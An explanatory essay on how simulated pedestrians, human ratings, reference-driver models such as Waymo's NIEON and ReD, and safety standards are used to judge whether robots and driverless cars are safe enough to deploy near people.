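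Trials among pedestrians are mostly of this second kind. In *NavIsaacLab*, a policy trained entirely in simulation drove a real robot through a school corridor and around a crowded lobby without further tuning. In one encounter, the robot moved slightly left, leaving enough room for someone coming the other way. In another, it found a way out between two people and an obstacle. The paper includes snapshots and the robot's path but no success rates. If each route counts as one run, two clean runs rule out only failure rates above 78%. The trial is useful evidence that the cameras, software and motors worked together in a real building, but it does not show whether the platform's elaborate simulated pedestrians helped. A policy trained with much simpler ones might have managed the same two routes.

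The earlier corridor trial in which people deliberately blocked the robot was more informative, because it tested a behaviour that the simulated pedestrians lacked.

Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024) distrust simulated pedestrians, so in *DR-MPC* they train their policy on real ones. Their robot starts with a conventional controller that follows a path, and reinforcement learning gradually adjusts its commands. A safety component detects unfamiliar situations and steers the robot away from likely collisions. In simulation, the method did much better than earlier ones. On a real robot, it learned from less than four hours of data to drive through various crowds with few errors. Simulation helped to choose the learning method, but the policy used in real crowds had learned from real people, so its success isn't evidence that a policy trained on simulated pedestrians would do as well.

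Trials can also measure how a robot affects the people around it. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) measures how many goals per second the robot and the person each reach in a confined space, and averages the two rates into a team score. Suppose one robot reaches four goals a minute while the person reaches five, and a pushier robot reaches five while the person reaches four. The team score is the same in both cases, and only the person's own rate shows that the pushier robot slowed the person down.

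The study also measures how much people turn away from the direction of their goal per metre walked and how sharply they accelerate. Testers could calculate all of these for simulated pedestrians too and compare them directly with the results for real people. They couldn't do this with the last measure, a questionnaire about mental effort, frustration and other demands, because simulated pedestrians don't experience any of these.

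### Whether comfort scores match what people report

Simulated tests usually score comfort by how close the robot comes to people. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores with human ratings. Raters watched overhead videos of a robot, read a short description of its errand, and rated each run on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They rated more than 4,400 runs, nearly all simulated. The table shows how each measure correlates with the ratings of runs set aside for testing.

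| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Share of run within 0.4 m of a person | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Share of run within 0.8 m of a person | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Largest number of people within 0.4 m | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
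| Network trained on ratings | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The usual measures correlate with the ratings in the expected directions, but none predicts them well on its own, and the best accounts for only about 17% of the variation. Smallest distance has almost no linear correlation with the ratings but a moderate rank correlation, probably because an extra 30 cm matters a lot when the robot is close and hardly at all when it is across the room. This could also be why the 0.4 m threshold works better than the 0.8 m one.

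The last row is for SN26, a neural network that Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues trained to predict the ratings. It accounts for about 64% of the variation, but the comparison favours it because it combines many measures, including most of those in the table, and learned how to weigh them from other ratings by the same people. Comparing it with a simple weighted sum of the usual measures, fitted to the same ratings, would be fairer. When Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues removed groups of inputs, SN26's accuracy fell most without those for collisions and for intrusions into personal space. The usual measures are therefore useful in combination, even though each predicts the ratings poorly by itself.

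Unlike a fixed distance, SN26 can also take account of the robot's errand. A language model converts the description into ten numbers, such as the urgency of the task and the distance the robot should keep. For a robot looking for a fire extinguisher during a fire, SN26 gives very low scores to slow runs and penalises close passes less. For one carrying samples of a deadly virus, it penalises speed. These scores agree with common sense, but they are the network's own output for new simulated scenes that nobody rated. In the tests on rated runs, leaving out the inputs for urgency and preferred speed made almost no difference.

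On a scale from 0 to 1, SN26's predictions differ from a single person's rating by 0.16 on average. For a set of control videos that many people rated, they differ from the mean rating by only 0.05. Much of the larger error must come from disagreement between raters, which no network could predict without knowing who was watching. A developer could use SN26 to estimate how a group would rate a robot, but not to identify which person would find it frightening.

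The study had also removed some of that disagreement beforehand by excluding 27 of its 49 raters, most often because they had skipped control questions or contradicted themselves. Six were excluded because their opinions were too far from the average. Excluding outliers is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it would also remove someone who really dislikes being near robots.

Watching from above is a poor substitute for encountering the robot. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) describes the SEAN TOGETHER data, in which people follow a robot through a warehouse in virtual reality and then rate it. Researchers have used such data to predict, from a robot's path and surroundings, how competent it seems. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) presents a model that predicts both perceived competence and how clear the robot's intention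 seems, more accurately than the best earlier method. When a robot's movement would make a poor impression, the model can also propose a different one, and the paper reports an 83% improvement in perceived competence for such cases.

A behaviour with a high predicted rating may not satisfy real people. A developer who searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted rating will tend to find one that the predictor overrates, so new people should rate the result. People may also find a robot competent but be uncomfortable around it, for example when it swiftly takes the shortest path past someone's elbow.

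### Keyboard, headset and physical robot

Tests over the web are the cheapest way to involve many people. PARTNR had 129 participants, compared with eight in *Assistive VR Gym* and five in the arm-washing trial. Web tests are good for finding out whether people can work out what a robot is doing and divide a task with it. But someone looking at a screen can't glance over their shoulder or feel a robot brush past. They also have to decide to press a key to step aside, whereas a person in a corridor may step aside without noticing.

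Virtual reality restores the person's height, posture and reach, and some of the sense of being close to a machine. The headset and hand controllers can't reproduce the pressure of a washcloth or the weight of a cup. If a policy pressed too hard, the participant would feel nothing, even if the simulator recorded the force. Participants in virtual reality also couldn't have felt the light towel pressure that caused the misses in the physical washing trial.

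Only physical tests include real contact, noise and momentum, but safety precautions limit what happens in them. Researchers usually cap the robot's speed and force, keep an emergency stop within reach, and leave out the policies most likely to hurt someone. Dangerous policies may therefore be tested only in simulation, which makes the simulator's predictions of the worst outcomes the hardest to check. Because participants know about these precautions, they may stand closer to the robot than they would at home, so it encounters fewer people who back away.

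In any of these settings, people behave differently when they know they are in a study. Someone who has agreed to spend an hour tidying with a robot will probably finish the task even if the robot makes it slower. At home, they might switch it off after ten minutes, so a 92% success rate in the study would be a poor predictor of success at home. Some participants also give generous ratings to be polite to the researchers. If each person tries several policies without knowing which is which, much of this generosity cancels out when the policies are compared, so the differences between ratings are more trustworthy than the ratings themselves.

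A trial in an open lobby can include passers-by who have not volunteered. They are more likely than volunteers to be in a hurry, carry a tray or ignore the robot, but researchers rarely know why they moved as they did and can't easily repeat the encounter. Trials of robots that feed or wash people have no passers-by to observe. The patients most likely to push the spoon away are also unlikely to volunteer for a feeding study, so their reactions may be missing from both the real trials and the simulator.

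## How simulated results enter the decision to deploy

Before a robot is deployed in public, someone has to decide which scores are good enough. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) takes two kinds of pass mark from ISO 34502, an international standard on testing automated vehicles with scenarios. One is a maximum rate of dangerous events, such as less than one in a given number of hours of driving. The other is a reference driver model, which simulates a careful and competent driver in the same emergencies the car faces. The car should avoid any crash that the model would have avoided.

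A developer can compare the car with a model of a reference driver by putting both in the same emergency, however rare it is. This avoids the difficult task of measuring how often each emergency occurs on real roads. A crash rate can't be estimated without those frequencies, so the comparison doesn't yield one. Kusano and colleagues don't weight their scenarios by frequency or try to estimate a crash rate from them.

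### A driver who never looks away

Waymo's first reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired" with "eyes on the conflict"), is never drunk, tired or busy with a phone. Kusano (2023) acknowledges that no real driver can achieve this, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

NIEON's response time depends on how suddenly the danger develops. As Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) explains, the clock starts when another road user does something surprising. People react quickly to an abrupt surprise and more slowly to a car that drifts gradually out of its lane. Waymo fitted a straight line to recordings of drivers who had their eyes on the road:

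$$t_{\text{response}}=a+b\,t_{\text{ramp}},$$

where t_ramp is the time the surprising event takes to develop fully. With invented values of 0.4 s for a and 0.8 for b, the driver responds after 0.56 s to a child who appears within 0.2 s, and after 2.0 s to a car that takes 2 s to drift across. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, note that UN rules for automated lane keeping use a fixed response time, which would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

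Scanlon and colleagues used reconstructions of ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. In simulation, they replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's unexpected move with Waymo's software. Emergency braking or steering was needed in 16 conflicts, and the software prevented a crash in 12 of them (75%), compared with 10 (62.5%) for NIEON. Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

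A lead of two crashes is weak evidence, but the injury results are more consistent. Scanlon and colleagues report a lower injury risk with Waymo's software than with NIEON in every case, which must include all six in which NIEON crashed. If the two were equally good, the software would have the lower risk in all six only about one time in 64.

NIEON enters each conflict at the speed Waymo's car had chosen. This isolates the emergency response, but the comparison therefore doesn't measure caution beforehand. Yet according to Waymo, its software prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing early for a car turning left. Those cases never became conflicts, so they aren't among the 16.

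### The test before a launch

Waymo runs its collision avoidance test before it lets its cars drive without a human driver in a new area. Engineers build a library of emergency scenarios from crash databases, recorded driving and their knowledge of the area. When Waymo prepared to move from suburban Chandler to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its recordings showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians there. The engineers added scenarios in which a person breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

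Staff act out many of the scenes at safe distances on a closed track while a car records them with its sensors. Engineers can then change the other road users' positions or speeds in the simulator to turn a harmless scene into an emergency.

New software passes if it has no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. It must meet both conditions within each group of similar scenarios, and overall for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It doesn't have to match NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON has an unfair advantage. The simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for NIEON and keeps whichever turns out best, while a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

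A serious injury event is a crash in which the estimated chance of serious injury reaches a threshold. The threshold is 5% for crashes between vehicles and 10% for most crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For child pedestrians it is 1.5%, because the injury estimates don't account for age.

Waymo sets how strict the test is through the constant a in the response-time formula, and small changes in a matter. At 25 mph, a driver who starts braking 0.2 s later needs another 2.2 m to stop. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s² and the quicker one stops just short of a pedestrian, the slower one hits the pedestrian at about 12 mph. Kusano and colleagues say that Waymo uses a quicker NIEON for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles and tightens its targets over time.

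The test leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo covers with other methods. It also doesn't estimate the risk that an emergency stop causes a second crash, for example with a car behind. Within these limits, Waymo (2022) reports that its system consistently matched or outperformed NIEON, both for collisions in general and for those that could cause serious injury.

### A reference driver that can change its mind

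In June 2026 Waymo introduced the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, while ReD also keeps reassessing the situation and can change its plan halfway through a manoeuvre. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, describes the research model. Four of its seven authors work at Waymo.

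Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, holds that people choose actions that should lead to observations they expect and prefer. A driver, for example, expects and prefers to stay in the lane, keep up speed and not hit anything.

The model sees the car ahead as an image that grows as it gets closer, an effect known as looming. For a car of width w at distance d, with the gap closing at speed u, the image covers an angle φ that grows at the rate

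$$\dot\varphi\approx\frac{w\,u}{d^2}.$$

The model doesn't detect that a car ahead is getting closer unless the angle the car takes up in view grows faster than a threshold rate. With a threshold of 0.003 radians per second, for example, the approach of a 1.8 m wide car 60 m ahead registers only once the gap is closing at 6 m/s. At 20 m, 0.7 m/s is enough.

Next, the model predicts what the other car will do. It starts with a set of possible positions and movements for the car and projects each one forward with some random variation. It gives more weight to futures in which the other driver obeys the rules, so it doesn't brake for every oncoming car that could cross the centre line. Once the other driver breaks a rule, it reduces that extra weight.

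The model then checks how badly its current plan is likely to turn out and adds the result to a running total of surprise. It makes a completely new plan only when the total reaches a threshold. It samples a limited number of plans, looks for better ones near the most promising, and picks one that balances safety against losing speed, leaving the lane, and braking or steering harshly. Because it considers only a limited number of plans, the model may miss the best way out, as a hurried person might.

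In one simulation, the model follows another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 s. When the car ahead brakes hard, the model takes 0.6 s to detect the braking, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise to trigger a new plan, and 0.2 s to move its foot to the brake. It stays in its lane because braking is enough to prevent a crash. At 25 m/s with a gap of 1 s, braking might not be enough, so it brakes and steers around the car.

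Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to human data from two kinds of emergency. In one, a car ahead brakes, and the data came from earlier driving studies. Like people, the model responded more slowly when the gap was larger and braked harder when the situation was more urgent. The data were too sparse to check rigorously when people brake and when they swerve.

The second came from a driving simulator in Leeds, where an oncoming car moved into the participant's lane at one of three angles. Most people escaped towards the opposite lane when the angle was steep and towards the shoulder when it was shallow. At the medium angle, most crashed. The model did the same, although at the shallow angle it typically steered at least half a second later than people.

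The third test used simulator data from Guelph, Canada, in which a car turned right on red into the participant's path. The model was not tuned further for this test. The data included 26 human responses for each of two versions of the scenario. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 s of the participants'. Like the participants, the model avoided most crashes when the other car had first stopped at the line, but often crashed when it had not.

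These results are good evidence for ReD as a model of human behaviour, but they also show why it is problematic as a pass mark for deployment. At the medium angle in the Leeds test, the model crashed in 82.3% of runs, so a car that crashed in 80% of them would pass. When the model could consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%, so a better planner could have avoided many of those crashes. Waymo describes ReD as a careful, competent driver, but the paper shows only that the model resembles people who took part in driving studies.

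Waymo also says that ReD can model how a driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts altogether, and that it could run automatically on thousands of scenarios. The published comparisons with human data involve only one other vehicle at a time, and that vehicle doesn't react to what the model does. Schumann and colleagues say that looming doesn't cover sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street, and that dealing with several road users hidden behind obstacles needs further work.

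### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between her car and a large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

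Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her and that, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post doesn't name the model or show the calculation. The model was probably NIEON, since ReD's paper had not yet appeared.

The claim depends heavily on the human's response time. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from the human braking 0.3 s later. A human who reacted 0.1 s faster than the modelled one would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one who reacted 0.1 s slower at about 16. The claim is plausible, because computers can react faster than people, but nobody can check it without knowing the response time Waymo used for the human.

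The starting speed matters even more. If the model was NIEON, the modelled human was also driving at 17 mph. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety researcher Koopman objects that such models measure the reaction to a child who is already visible, not whether the driver should have been more careful before she appeared. He argues that a child stepping out from among stopped cars is ordinary at school drop-off, and that a careful driver adjusts to it in advance.

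Waymo's own figures support the importance of speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it completely from any speed up to

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 15.9\ \text{mph}.$$

At 15 mph, the limit that applied 40 feet earlier, the car would have stopped before it reached the girl. A human with the modelled driver's slower response would have stopped in time from 12 mph, assuming the same 7 m/s² braking and a response time of at least a third of a second. Waymo's figures are rounded, and the calculation assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from the car. It also doesn't show whether a careful driver would have slowed down that much.

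NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says it will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school (quoted in Koopman). It noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. As of its preliminary account in March 2026, the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, called on Waymo to release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The published version of ReD could not settle the argument because it cannot detect a pedestrian's sideways movement.

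### Who sets the standard

Waymo develops the car, the simulator, the scenarios and the reference driver, and decides how strict the reference driver should be. A company in this position could make its own test easier, even without meaning to, by improving the parts that make its car look good.

Waymo can reply that it has published its methods in more detail than the law requires and that its NIEON driver model is more attentive than any real driver. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies road safety, says in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* that Waymo has "been the best of the companies doing this". Waymo has also released the research code for its active inference model and says it is working with regulators and SAE, an engineering standards body, to build consensus on such models.

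The code allows other researchers to compare the model with new human data and find its mistakes, but they can't repeat Waymo's test without Waymo's driving software, scenarios and simulator. The code's non-commercial licence covers published benchmarks, but a company that wanted to use the code to approve its own cars would presumably need a different licence.

Even if the model were completely open, people would still disagree about which standard to use. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* treats Koopman's careful and competent driver, who slows down when the surroundings call for it, as a stricter benchmark than a driver who is merely always attentive. A regulator could require a developer to test both how the car responds to an emergency and how fast it is going when the emergency begins. The second test needs a reference driver that chooses its own speed.

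Real driving can check the simulated results, but only after deployment. Quartz (2026) reports that the service had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes, over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. The research included a collaboration with the insurer Swiss Re. This is much stronger evidence about the service than 16 simulated conflicts, though it covers only mapped urban roads in five cities. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for most other operators. Those operators publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to, according to IIHS, a US road safety institute funded by insurers.

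### Safety cases and credible simulators

A reference driver comparison can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Kusano says that Waymo's broader case also considers whether the car behaves as other road users expect. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case for autonomous products but doesn't set a pass mark.

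For the hospital delivery robot, the main claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk in certain corridors at up to 0.6 m/s. One supporting claim could be that it caused no active collisions in 100,000 simulated meetings. Relying on this result assumes that the simulated visitors move and react like real ones, which also needs evidence. Writing out the argument helps an assessor find unsupported claims. In many of the studies described earlier, the unsupported claim would be that the simulated humans behave like real ones.

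The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurate it is, whether its software and data are sound, whether the people using it are qualified, and whether it suits the purpose. In practice, the manufacturer has to:

- document the models, their versions, their assumptions and the origin of their data
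- compare simulated results with physical tests
- state the range of conditions in which the comparison holds, and how large the remaining error could be.

The same regulation suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of non-stop driving by a thousand cars. Approval before launch therefore has to rely on other evidence. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has drawn up global rules for automated driving on similar principles, including a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer, tests, and monitoring after launch.

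Before each new driverless launch, Waymo compares its simulator with physical tests by repeating about 70 simulated scenarios on a track with the same software, using soft mannequins as pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one, which usually means the simulated car brakes no earlier. When Kusano and colleagues ran the whole evaluation about ten times with identical software, the collision score varied by no more than about 1.5% of the scenarios in a group.

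Accepting only errors that make the car look worse is a sensible precaution, but the simulator and the track can still produce the same number of collisions in different scenarios. The mannequins test the car's sensing, braking and steering, but they can't show whether a real pedestrian would have stopped or jumped back. This limitation matters less for Waymo's test, where the emergency is often over within a second or two, than for a robot that shares a corridor with people all day.

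### Robots outside traffic

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, appeared in a new edition in 2025 that took in the limits on contact first set out in ISO/TS 15066. It offers two main ways to protect people who work near a moving robot. One is to keep a minimum distance between them. Leaving out margins for measurement error, a robot moving at speed v that takes t_r seconds to react and then brakes at rate d needs a distance of

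$$S=1.6\left(t_r+\frac{v}{d}\right)+v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

If a person is assumed to walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, and the robot reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 2.7 m to stop before reaching them when travelling at 1.5 m/s, and 1.8 m at 1.0 m/s. A robot that can see only 2 m past a blind corner therefore has to approach the corner at not much more than 1 m/s.

The other way is to allow contact but limit its force. The standard model treats the robot and a part of the body as two masses with a spring between them, so a collision at speed v produces a force of

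$$F=v\sqrt{\mu k},\qquad \mu=\left(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}.$$

For the chest, the spring constant k is 25,000 N/m, the body's effective mass m_H is 40 kg, and the limit for a brief impact is 280 N. A robot arm with an effective mass m_R of 10 kg may therefore move towards someone's chest at up to about 0.63 m/s.

The people in these formulas are also simulated humans, of the simplest kind. One walks straight towards the robot at a constant speed, and the other is a weight on a spring. An engineer can calculate with them and then check the results with a force gauge. The formulas don't depend on how the robot chooses its movements, so they also apply to a learned policy. A factory can surround the policy with a conventional safety system that slows the arm whenever someone comes too close, in which case the policy's simulated safety record hardly matters for approval.

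The same arrangement doesn't work for a robot that feeds or washes people, because it can't do its job from a distance. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but the 2014 edition predates policies of this kind. Neither it nor ISO 10218 has a procedure like the EU's credibility assessment for accepting simulated encounters with people as evidence about a learned policy. Cutting the power to a humanoid robot that balances on two legs creates another hazard, because the robot falls, possibly onto someone. ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that have to keep their balance, but it is still a draft, so manufacturers can't yet use it to decide what simulated evidence is enough.

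The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent assessment for certain safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". This requirement could be read to include or exclude a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The regulation sets general safety goals but doesn't specify how many simulated runs, or which simulated humans, would be enough to show that a learned policy meets them.

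### Independent testers

Companies have begun to sell tests where the standards give little guidance. Safeworld, a start-up founded by Ding Zhao, Kyle Wong and Simo Rachidi, has come out of stealth with more than $12 million in funding. According to Cadena 3's *Safeworld busca convencer sobre la seguridad de los robots generativos de IA*, the company builds a digital copy of a customer's site and simulates thousands of situations in which people meet the robot. Wong gives the example of a blind corner in a factory, where the customer needs to know what speed or stopping distance will prevent a collision. The company also tests what happens when a robot trips and falls, which is hard to test repeatedly with a real robot.

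For the blind corner, the formula in the previous section gives an answer for somebody walking at 1.6 m/s. A simulation can add people who run, carry boxes that block their view, or step back into the robot's path, but it improves on the formula only if those people behave realistically. Vishal Dugar, the technology chief of Gritt Robotics, whose robots help install solar panels, worked with Safeworld on such simulations. He says that verification has to be empirical because formally proving these robots safe is difficult, and that robots must cope with people who look and behave in many different ways. Cadena 3's report describes Safeworld's simulated humans as realistic but doesn't compare them with real people.

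An outside tester removes the conflict of interest that arises when developers test their own robots, but it can introduce another, because the developer usually pays for the test and can switch to a different tester. Zhao expects Safeworld to become profitable because anyone who wants to deploy a robot will need to pay it. A tester could reduce the conflict by publishing its pass marks and validation data in advance, so that customers can't negotiate them after a bad result.

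The chip maker NVIDIA runs a laboratory that inspects robots and autonomous vehicles for functional safety, cybersecurity and compliance with AI rules. FORT Robotics (2026), a member of the inspection scheme, describes it as the first laboratory of its kind to receive accreditation from the US body ANAB. Accreditation concerns an inspector's competence and procedures, and doesn't show that a particular simulator predicts injuries. NVIDIA also sells computers and software for such robots. FORT's product with NVIDIA adds cameras and other sensors to the building so that a robot can slow down for people its own sensors can't see. At a blind corner, this could prevent a collision even if the simulated pedestrians hadn't behaved like real ones.
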